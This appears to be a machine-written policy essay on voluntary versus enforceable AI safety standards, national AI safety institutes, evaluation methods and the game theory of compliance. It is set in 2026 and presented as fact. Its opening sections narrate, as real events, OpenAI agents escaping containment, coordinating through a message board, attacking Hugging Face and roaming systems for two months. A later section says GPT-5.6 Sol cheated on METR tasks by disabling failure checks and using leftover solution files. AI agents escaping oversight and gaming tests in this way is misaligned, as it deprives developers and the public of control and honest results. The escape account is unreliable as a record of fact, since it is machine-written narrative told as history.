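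Australia accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this did not create a duty to report incidents or set a start date for one. The government plans a new regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. It is also considering an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. The Romanian article *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Australian parliament that they supported a duty to report incidents.

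According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This seems sensible, because OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records. A company that expected a fine for whatever it found would have good reason not to search.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, according to the technical report it published in August. By then the agents had been moving through other systems, including a cluster of OpenAI's own computers, for about two months, The Indian Express reported.

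OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had been working together during an evaluation and that about 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). OpenAI had missed several chances to notice. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board.

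A power to block releases would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI was still testing the models and had not asked to release them. It would not have prevented the Medicare breach either, because that harm also came from a model in internal use. OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar gap, because its risk processes apply to models the company has deployed externally, but to internal ones only "in some cases".

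Three powers could have applied before July. An authority that licensed the training and testing of frontier models could have set conditions on how developers isolate their agents, and suspended OpenAI's work if it broke those conditions. Inspectors could have examined the test environment. If the law had required developers to report early signs of agents acting outside their task, officials might have heard about the message board in May and ordered a halt.

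Of these, the reporting duty combined with a power to halt internal tests looks the most useful, but it might still have failed. OpenAI's staff saw the sign in May and did not understand it, and a regulator reading a short report about it could easily have made the same mistake. OpenAI also had a strong reason to keep its agents contained, since they exposed some of its own internal data. Its failure looks more like poor containment and monitoring than a refusal to take precautions. A good technical standard for isolating agents and following up alerts might therefore have helped more than the threat of a fine, if OpenAI had followed it.

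The lack of legal powers made a clearer difference after the attack. OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation. The company limited the scope to the week of the attack and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express. METR still produced a 91-page report, the fullest account available at the time. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months but in less depth, so outsiders must rely on the company's account for most of the period.

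Public bodies can make enforceable demands for evidence. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. California's attorney general has served an investigative subpoena. These bodies rely on general powers, including those under consumer-protection law, and did not need an AI licensing system to begin.

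Nguyen and colleagues warn that calling agents "rogue" could lead investigators to study the models' behaviour and overlook how managers designed the test and what they decided. Evidence of those decisions is mostly in internal messages and meeting notes, which a company can leave out of a voluntary investigation.

### Unused powers and softer sanctions

A defender of voluntary standards can reply that authorities may not use the powers they have. The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash in October 2018. It let the aircraft keep flying until 13 March 2019, three days after a second crash had killed 157 people and after China and the European Union had acted. In a smaller Australian example, the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

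Regulators can lack staff or nerve, or depend too heavily on the companies they oversee. A weak regulator may even do harm if the public wrongly assumes it is checking things. But a regulator that has not used a power can still use it later. When the FAA finally grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, every airline in the United States had to stop flying it, including those that wanted to continue. A voluntary standards body that changed its mind about an AI model could only issue a warning.

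Voluntary schemes also have sanctions. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, and an evaluator can publish a failure. Losing a certificate hurts a developer when customers, insurers or government buyers require one. Many large companies already ask their software suppliers for security certificates, and frontier developers sell to those companies, so the loss could cost a developer significant revenue. The threat of this would probably be enough to make a developer fix its record-keeping or report incidents in the agreed format.

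Withdrawing a certificate is much less likely than a legal ban to hold back a valuable model. The developer may legally go on selling it, and customers who need the most capable system may care less about the certificate. Withdrawal also has no effect on a company that never applied for one. The sanction is slow too, since a certifier normally gives a company time to correct its faults first, and the developer could release another model in the meantime.

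Publishing a failure is quicker and doesn't depend on pressure from customers. It can also get people with legal powers involved, as the disclosures about Hugging Face helped to do. But the evaluator must know about the failure and be free to describe it, and both usually depend on an agreement with the developer. METR could publish what it learned about one week in July, but it had no right to investigate the rest of the two months.

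## What national AI safety institutes can contribute

METR could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access. A national AI safety institute has government backing, and its staff may be able to use classified knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks. But the British and American institutes also need developers' consent to test unreleased models.

### The UK AI Security Institute

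The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test whether models could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, try to get past developers' safeguards, and publish testing tools such as Inspect, which other evaluators use.

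The UK's AISI has no statutory powers over developers, so it gets access to unreleased models by agreement. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. By that November, Hersey (2024) wrote in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that Labour appeared to be leaning away from requiring developers to submit models for testing.

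AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch in autumn 2024. They had "a limited period" with o1 and gave OpenAI their findings before its release, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institutes then published a summary and a technical report.

AISI's ability to publish over a developer's objection depends on the type of model. AISI needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download. For an unreleased closed model, its right to publish depends on its agreement with the developer, and most of these testing terms are not public. Even an institute with a clear right to publish would have to consider whether the developer would still share its next model as early if it published over an objection.

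AISI is not a regulator and cannot block a release. It can warn the developer and tell ministers, but the developer decides what to do about the findings.

### CAISI and its agreements with developers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It is part of NIST, which writes technical guidance and issues no licences. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it new instructions. CAISI became the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, with a focus on national security risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. The department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. Other governments have reason to consider these instructions when assessing OpenAI's proposal that CAISI lead a common effort.

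CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. These allowed the institute to examine major new models before and after release, and to do joint research on their risks. In 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The five companies include most of the leading American developers but no Chinese ones.

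The agreements have already led to some fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It had a strong commercial reason to do so, but it might not have had one to comply if CAISI had asked it to delay a profitable model for three months.

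CAISI has published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the models' weights. To evaluate an unreleased closed model, CAISI depends on the developer's cooperation, much as AISI does.

CAISI has no power to block a release either. But it is part of the department that enforces export controls, and that department used them against two Anthropic models in June 2026. A developer might reasonably worry that CAISI's testers could share a bad result with the officials who enforce those controls. This gives CAISI's findings more weight than AISI's, but it could also make companies less willing to share a model early.

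### Six other institutes

The other national institutes vary widely in their form, and several are closer to research programmes than to inspectorates.

| Country | Where the institute sits | Footing and work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-affiliated body | No regulatory powers; publishes guides to evaluating AI and to attacking it in order to find weaknesses |
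| Singapore | The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Research and testing; has led much of the joint testing with other institutes |
| Korea | A state-funded electronics research institute | The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute, but the science ministry enforces the Act |
| Canada | The federal innovation department | Research, partly through other Canadian research bodies |
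| India | A group of universities and research bodies under the government's IndiaAI Mission | Research and testing tools; no power over releases |
| France | INESIA, which coordinates existing bodies such as the national cybersecurity agency | Evaluation and research, without a new legal entity |

Safety institutes outside the United States and the United Kingdom can test whether safeguards work in languages such as Japanese and Korean, an ability the US and UK institutes lack. Their participation also matters because a standard that only two countries helped to write would have little claim to be international.

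### The International Network

The institutes launched their International Network in San Francisco in November 2024. Delegates pledged $11 million for research on protecting against fraud and nonconsensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The Network's directors met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December.

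In San Diego the members dropped "safety institutes" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which took over as coordinator, said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Measurement is a narrower task than safety, but it is the one that ten governments with different views of regulation are most likely to agree on.

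The members published eight points of agreement after that meeting, including stating an evaluation's purpose in advance, describing the methods well enough for others to repeat them, and giving estimates of uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also reports that members and industry had not settled how much testers should disclose about dangerous capabilities, or how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. A rigid template makes reports easier to compare but may not suit every test.

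The latest meeting took place in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. OpenAI's list of institutes differs slightly because it includes India and Germany, which are not members in their own right. China is not a member either.

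The meeting coincided with the Network's first guide for evaluators outside AI companies. Evaluators often adjust their instructions to a model until it performs well. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score comes out too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) therefore recommends using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest unseen until the end. It also recommends recording the exact model version, the company serving it, the settings, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

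The guide covers tests that a computer can score automatically. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, measures of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. But OpenAI wants to measure how much research AI systems do on their own, which requires tests of agents. Members plan to work on agents next. A government that wants to know whether a score indicates danger also needs somebody to interpret it.

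### What the joint tests found

The Network has run three joint testing exercises, mainly to improve the methods that institutes use to test advanced AI.

In the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. They used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, questions about a given text that the model should sometimes decline to answer, and general knowledge in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but this didn't matter for a trial of the process. The teams met weekly and recorded their choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long an answer could be. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that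 minor differences in method could affect the results even with familiar benchmarks.

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model classified each reply as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the classifications.

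Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. A more useful finding for a standard is that the automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15% in Telugu, and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the judge often missed. An institute that used only the automated judge would therefore have reported different results from one that used human reviewers, and the error would have varied by language.

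Translation also changed what a test measured. Canada's reviewers evaluated the Cantonese replies as if the users were Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user was legal. A common set of questions needs local versions, and somebody has to check that they are equally hard.

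The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better of the two agents behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its best language, and the other in about 35%. The best results in the earlier test of conversations were about 99%. The models and tasks differed, so this is only weak evidence that agents are less safe than chatbots.

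The scoring rules complicate the comparison further. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, explain that an agent passed a malicious task only by refusing outright. On harmless tasks that were easy to handle carelessly, an agent also failed if it could not use the tools. An agent could therefore get a low safety score because it had trouble using the tools, and its developer could raise the score by making it more capable. The two automated judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks and were more lenient in most languages.

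Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity part on two open models. They began with identical settings and then changed them one at a time:

- With more randomness in the answers, one model's accuracy fell, while the other's hardly changed. A standard that fixed a single setting for all models could favour one of them.
- Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warns that a limit this low could still hide the abilities of a stronger model.
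- The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were.

These are small exercises, and the second mostly relied on a single run of each test. They also show how careful the institutes are with developers. The report on the second exercise names both models but does not match them to their scores, even though anyone could download the models and repeat the test. This sensibly keeps attention on methods, but a safety standard would eventually have to attach results to named models.

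### From a test method to an international standard

The usual route to an international standard would start with an institute's own method. NIST published draft guidance on automated evaluations, and the Network's guide builds on it. The next step could be what NIST calls a "zero draft", a preliminary standard made as thorough as possible before it enters the private standards process. A group in the NIST AI Consortium, which began in 2023 with more than 280 organisations, is writing such drafts on testing. A national standards body could then propose the text to the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, where it would go through the normal stages and votes.

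An AI safety institute has no vote in an international standards body, but it can advise its country's standards body or get one of its experts into the drafting group. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares this arrangement with two others that would give the institutes more control. It rates all three on how fast they could respond to new technology, how widely other countries would accept the resulting standards, and how much technical expertise they would have.

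| Who takes part | China's place | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (the United States and its allies) | Outside | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | A main party | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
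| All members of the ISO/IEC subcommittee | A member with the same vote as others | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

The ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements. One of the examples is odd, because the paper reports that NIST thought interpretability needed more basic research before anyone could standardise it. The general trade-off is still convincing, since a small group of similar countries can move faster but is less likely to persuade the rest.

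OpenAI's proposal is closest to the first arrangement. The paper predicts resistance to such a text, especially from China, and in 2024 the British institute had no mandate to set standards. The second arrangement looks better for incidents, because the United States and China could agree on what to report to each other without agreeing on how to regulate AI.

In 2024 China had no formal counterpart to the institutes, so the paper suggested bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. There is now at least some Chinese interest in common tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence, and that countries share incident reports. The head of a Beijing safety institute and a Cambridge researcher led the report, with contributors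 from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei. It does not represent any government's position, so it is only a sign that technical talks are possible.

The arrangements can also work in sequence. The Network could write and test a method quickly, then submit it to ISO and IEC, where China and the countries without an institute would get a vote. This would give the method wider acceptance, although the committee could change the text or take years over it. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes a different link, between the institutes and the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which all 193 member states established. That could widen the discussion of what to measure, but the panel is a scientific body and cannot adopt an ISO standard.

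A country can join the Network without gaining much influence over its work. In the second joint test, Kenya reviewed the replies in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models or define the measures. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls the exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenya had a larger part in the third test, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools. If the Network wants its methods to count as international, contributions like this matter more than adding members.

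### METR's three answers for one model

A standards committee also needs something stable to standardise. METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are a good test of whether frontier measurement is stable enough.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon," the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to the success rates, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

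Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol difficult to evaluate. The Network's guide lists typical forms of cheating, such as looking up answers online, disabling a check that the model's work has failed, or finding a solution file left on the test computer. Evaluators can count such a run as a failure, exclude it, or count it as a success. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Because the long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, this choice can change the time horizon a great deal.

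METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR had warned a month earlier that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so only the lowest figure is within the reliable range.

There is a case for each way of counting runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures avoids crediting the model for work it did not do, but it might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Leaving them out may remove the hardest tasks and inflate the model's score. Counting them as successes greatly overstates the model's skill at the tasks, though someone worried about cyber attacks would want to know that it is good at finding loopholes.

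A standard could help quickly by requiring evaluators to publish all three figures and the number of runs affected. Without such a rule, one laboratory could report 11 hours and another 270 for models of the same ability. Defining cheating is harder, because a model that uses a forgotten file to finish a job might be breaking the rules of a test, but an employer might call the same behaviour resourceful. The International Network's guide covers how to prevent and detect cheating but sets no rule for scoring it.

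### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Another problem is that the same model can get very different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles that a player has to work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

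The model and the puzzles were the same, but the harness was different. A harness is the software that shows the model the current state of the game, manages what it can remember, and passes its moves back to the game. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model. The higher score came from a harness that used memory-management features OpenAI had designed.

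Under the Network's guide, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they can vary how they get answers from the model depending on the test's purpose. For a buyer comparing Astra with a competitor under equal conditions, 62.7% is the better figure. A government that wants to know what Astra can do for skilled users should look at 99.9%, since both criminals and customers will use whatever software works best.

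The higher score is usually more important for safety, but it is also harder to standardise. OpenAI knows how to get the best performance from its own model, while a small developer or an outside institute may not. An institute that tests a new model with a poor harness could wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for models scoring above 80%. Astra would score well below that threshold with one harness and well above it with the other. Its developer might advertise the higher score to customers and give the lower one to officials, and both would be accurate. A standard would need to name the harness for each purpose and let institutes try better ones. A model could then cross the threshold because somebody else had improved the harness, which is awkward for its developer but reflects how the risk changes.

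### How far standards can follow the frontier

Because of such problems, some researchers think the standards bodies should stay away from the newest questions. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness and bias in language models as their main case. The experts valued the international bodies for their reputation, careful procedures and broad membership. They also described difficulties with getting companies to adopt standards, who takes part, questions of values, and the speed and complexity of the technology.

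Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" issues, where knowledge is well established, and that other organisations, working as partners to regulators, should develop answers to "leading-edge" technical questions. National institutes are obvious candidates for the leading-edge work. Under this division, ISO and IEC could already standardise how to record a model's version and settings, while the institutes worked out how to score cheating or choose a harness.

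Fairness is an especially contested subject, so the argument may be too pessimistic about more technical measures. People can agree on whether an agent broke into a test computer even if they disagree about what is fair. But setting a limit in a standard still requires a value judgment, because a committee can't determine by experiment how much help with a cyber attack is too much.

The main reply is that a measurement standard can be corrected later. ISO and IEC normally revise a standard every five years, but *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that the committee can begin a revision at any time. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for modular standards with numbered versions, so that experts can replace one part and keep the rest. The Network already recommends version numbers for tests, with a new major version number for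 any significant design change.

This is a good answer to the complaint about speed if the institutes can keep up, but their record so far is mixed. The Network took 20 months from its launch to produce its first guide, about as long as one of ISO's faster tracks takes. The guide also leaves out agents, which the members had tested together a year earlier. The drafting itself may have been much quicker, since UK AISI only announced in February 2026 that more detailed guidance would follow later in the year.

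Frequent revision also makes it harder to track progress over time. If the Network replaces a test and the next model scores lower, nobody can tell whether the model is weaker or the questions are harder. Evaluators can solve this by running a few older models on both versions and comparing the scores. For closed models, developers would have to keep retired versions available to the institutes, which the testing agreements could require.

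## When companies follow a standard that nobody enforces

Even if the institutes agree on a sound test, a developer can decline to use it or ignore the result. Its choice depends partly on what its competitors do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can help show when developers might follow a standard without enforcement. Two simple games between developers A and B illustrate this. The numbers are invented, and each one represents how much a developer values an outcome, counting everything it cares about, such as profit, reputation and the safety of its own systems.

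### The format game and the delay game

In the format game, developers A and B each choose one of two formats for testing their models. Customers and governments want to compare the results, so each developer gets 3 if the formats match and 1 if they don't.

Once both use the same format, either A or B would fall from 3 to 1 by switching alone, so nobody has to inspect or punish them. The difficulty is settling on the same format in the first place, and a standards body can solve that by announcing one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives the example of Blu-ray and HD DVD competing to become the standard video disc, a contest in which governments had little reason to get involved.

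In the delay game, each developer has a new model and must either delay it and add safeguards or ship it now. Developer A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B delays | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A ships | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by shipping. If B ships, A gets 0 by delaying and 1 by shipping. So A does better by shipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both ship and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had delayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A standard that recommends delay doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so both developers would still ship, even if they had helped to write the standard and sincerely thought it was good.

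### What makes delay worthwhile

A large enough penalty changes the outcome. A gains 1 by shipping, whether B delays (4 instead of 3) or ships (1 instead of 0), so an expected penalty above 1 makes delay the better choice in both cases. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 4, which is everything a developer could earn by shipping alone, and with a 5% chance it must exceed 20. Better detection can make a much smaller penalty sufficient, and the institutes could help with detection.

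Besides a fine, the penalty could be lost customers, higher insurance premiums, or damage to the developer's own systems from an unsafe model. If A expects to lose 1.5 from such damage, it will delay even without a rule. But if a penalty applies only to members of a scheme, a developer that expects to break the rules has a reason not to join. Two developers could try to bind each other by contract instead, though an agreement between competitors to hold back products might break antitrust law.

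Developers also face this choice more than once. Suppose A and B play the delay game with every new model, with no final round, and each delays until the other ships early, then ships early in every later round. If A breaks the agreement, it gains 1 in that round, but in every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. If A values each round a third as much as the one before, those losses are worth 2/3 + 2/9 + 2/27 and so on, which adds up to 1, the same as the gain. The agreement to delay therefore holds if each developer values the next round at least a third as much as the current one.

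That threshold is fairly low, but it assumes that B sees the breach at once. If B discovers it only after A has shipped early twice, A collects its extra 1 twice before it loses anything, and the next round must be worth at least 58% of the present one. If discovery takes four rounds, the figure is 76%. OpenAI's agents moved through other systems for about two months before OpenAI itself understood what had happened, so a competitor would have had little chance of noticing.

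Retaliation can also increase the risk to the public. If A skips its safeguards and B punishes it by skipping its own, there are two unsafe models instead of one. A false accusation would have the same effect. B could retaliate for one round and then return to the standard, but this deters A only if the next round is worth at least half as much as the present one. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely, because two developers who ship early every time have no reason to stop.

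A developer is less likely to follow the standard if it believes that whoever leads now will win for good, because there may then be no next round to lose. Suppose A would value the next round at 80% of the present one but sees only a 40% chance that the contest will still be open. It then values the next round at 32% of the present one, just under the third needed to make holding back worthwhile, so it ships. The prize for shipping alone may also be larger. If it is 10 instead of 4, A must value the next round at 78% or more of the present one to hold back, even if it is sure there will be one.

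Recursive self-improvement gives this belief some support, since a developer might turn a small lead into a permanent one if its AI speeds up the developer's research. Governments have a similar worry. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems" for their security. The leading developers have overtaken one another often enough to make a permanent lead doubtful, but a company that believes one is possible will still act on that belief.

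Real developers may be freer to delay than A and B. OpenAI paused some of its work this autumn, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom. They did so without a common standard, which suggests that the payoff for a company that delays alone isn't always 0. Customers or regulators might give the company credit for delaying, or it might fear an accident more than losing a few weeks. But six weeks is a short delay, and the temptation to ship grows as a delay gets longer.

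### Where OpenAI's items belong

Most of the areas in OpenAI's September proposal contain a bit of both games.

| Item | Game | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for measuring capability and automated research | Format | Each developer's results are more useful if others use the same method |
| Definitions and severity levels for incidents | Format | Everyone benefits from using words in the same way |
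| Secure channels for warnings about vulnerabilities | Mostly format | A channel is useful only if others use it, though a warning may embarrass its sender |
| Reporting a particular incident | Delay | The company that reports bears the embarrassment, while others learn from it |
| Stopping automated research for human review | Delay | Competitors' research continues in the meantime |
| Minimum rigour for safeguards | Delay | Safeguards cost time and money, and much of the benefit goes to outsiders |

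Once developers agree on the items in the format game, the agreement should last. OpenAI already supports Appia, which it describes as an effort to make safety practices "interoperable across organizations, jurisdictions, and the supply chain", and companies have an ordinary commercial interest in that interoperability. Reaching agreement can still take time. In September there was no consensus on even the basic standards for independent evaluation, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

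Attaching consequences to a measure can also weaken companies' incentive to apply it honestly. Developers may willingly share a test of how much research their AI systems do alone, as long as the score has no consequences. If a high score means that people must stop and review the work, each developer has a reason to choose test settings that produce a low one. The capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November would create the same incentive. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

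The political scientists Abbott and Snidal (2001) draw a similar distinction in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, between standards that help people coordinate and standards that restrain harm to others, such as pollution. Private bodies can usually manage coordination well, because users want to follow the same standard. Restraining harm is more likely to need governments, which can monitor companies and make them bear the cost.

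Cihon (2019) applied this thinking to AI in *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was optimistic about the international standards bodies, noting that they had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and persuaded companies to spend significant sums on environmental management. The number of countries measures only adoption, however, and Cihon expected other institutions to enforce these "nominally voluntary" standards, for example through procurement rules, trade law or regulation. He also complained that the leading AI laboratories were absent from the standards committees. OpenAI has since taken a seat, but that doesn't settle how the standards would be enforced.

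### Internet protocols

The history of the internet is the best argument for voluntary standards. In the 1980s, two sets of rules for connecting computer networks competed. ISO committees planned one, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), with the backing of many governments. The other grew out of research for the US Defense Department, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, took over its development. The IETF wanted to see a proposal working before approving it. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes OSI as over-engineered, because its designers had to guess what users would need. The US government told its agencies to buy OSI products from 1990, but the IETF's protocols still won.

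Companies follow internet standards without enforcement almost entirely because a computer that uses different rules can't communicate with the rest. The same need for compatibility can keep an outdated standard in use. The IETF published a replacement for the internet's address system in the 1990s because the old one was running out of addresses, but in 2025 roughly half of Google's users still connected without it. An early format for testing AI could also stay in use after it stops being useful.

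Every packet of data carries its sender's address, which attackers forge to hide or to direct floods of traffic at a victim. In 2000 the IETF also advised networks to block outgoing packets with forged addresses. Networks have a reason to delay doing this, because each bears the cost of its own filtering while most of the victims it protects are elsewhere.

*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) measured how many networks followed the IETF's advice to block packets with forged addresses. Volunteers installed software that tried to send such packets from their computers and recorded whether they got out. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks tested let them through, almost two decades after the IETF gave its advice. The volunteers were not a random sample, so the true share could be higher or lower.

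Another of their results fits the theory less well. At least two thirds of the networks failed to block incoming packets falsely labeled as coming from inside the network, although blocking them protects the network itself. Some operators evidently neglect even precautions that are in their own interest, perhaps because they don't know about the problem. A good standard with clear instructions could help them even if nobody is penalized for ignoring it.

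### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry feared strict new laws, and at the end of the decade its trade association launched Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The association didn't require outside inspections in the programme's first decade, and it expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

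King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They followed about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the total expected for its size and industry. This let them compare members with non-members before and after the programme began.

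The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their industries. After the programme started, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and then do little. The companies reported their own emissions, so the figures may contain errors, but false reports would bias the comparison only if members and non-members misreported differently.

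Companies chose whether to join, and members might have improved slowly for some other reason. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

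The two results seem to differ because the harm falls on different people. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on people living nearby. Members seem to have used the association's advice where it protected them and neglected it where it benefited others. The exact percentages depend heavily on the statistical method, but the pattern matches the prediction of the delay game.

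Frontier developers face both kinds of harm. Agents that escape can harm the developer itself, as OpenAI's did. A model that helps a stranger attack somebody else's network is more like pollution. The developer may be embarrassed and perhaps sued, but the victim suffers most of the damage.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees (1994) named his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared danger. Chemical companies had much the same fear after Bhopal, so fear alone can't explain why the two schemes turned out differently.

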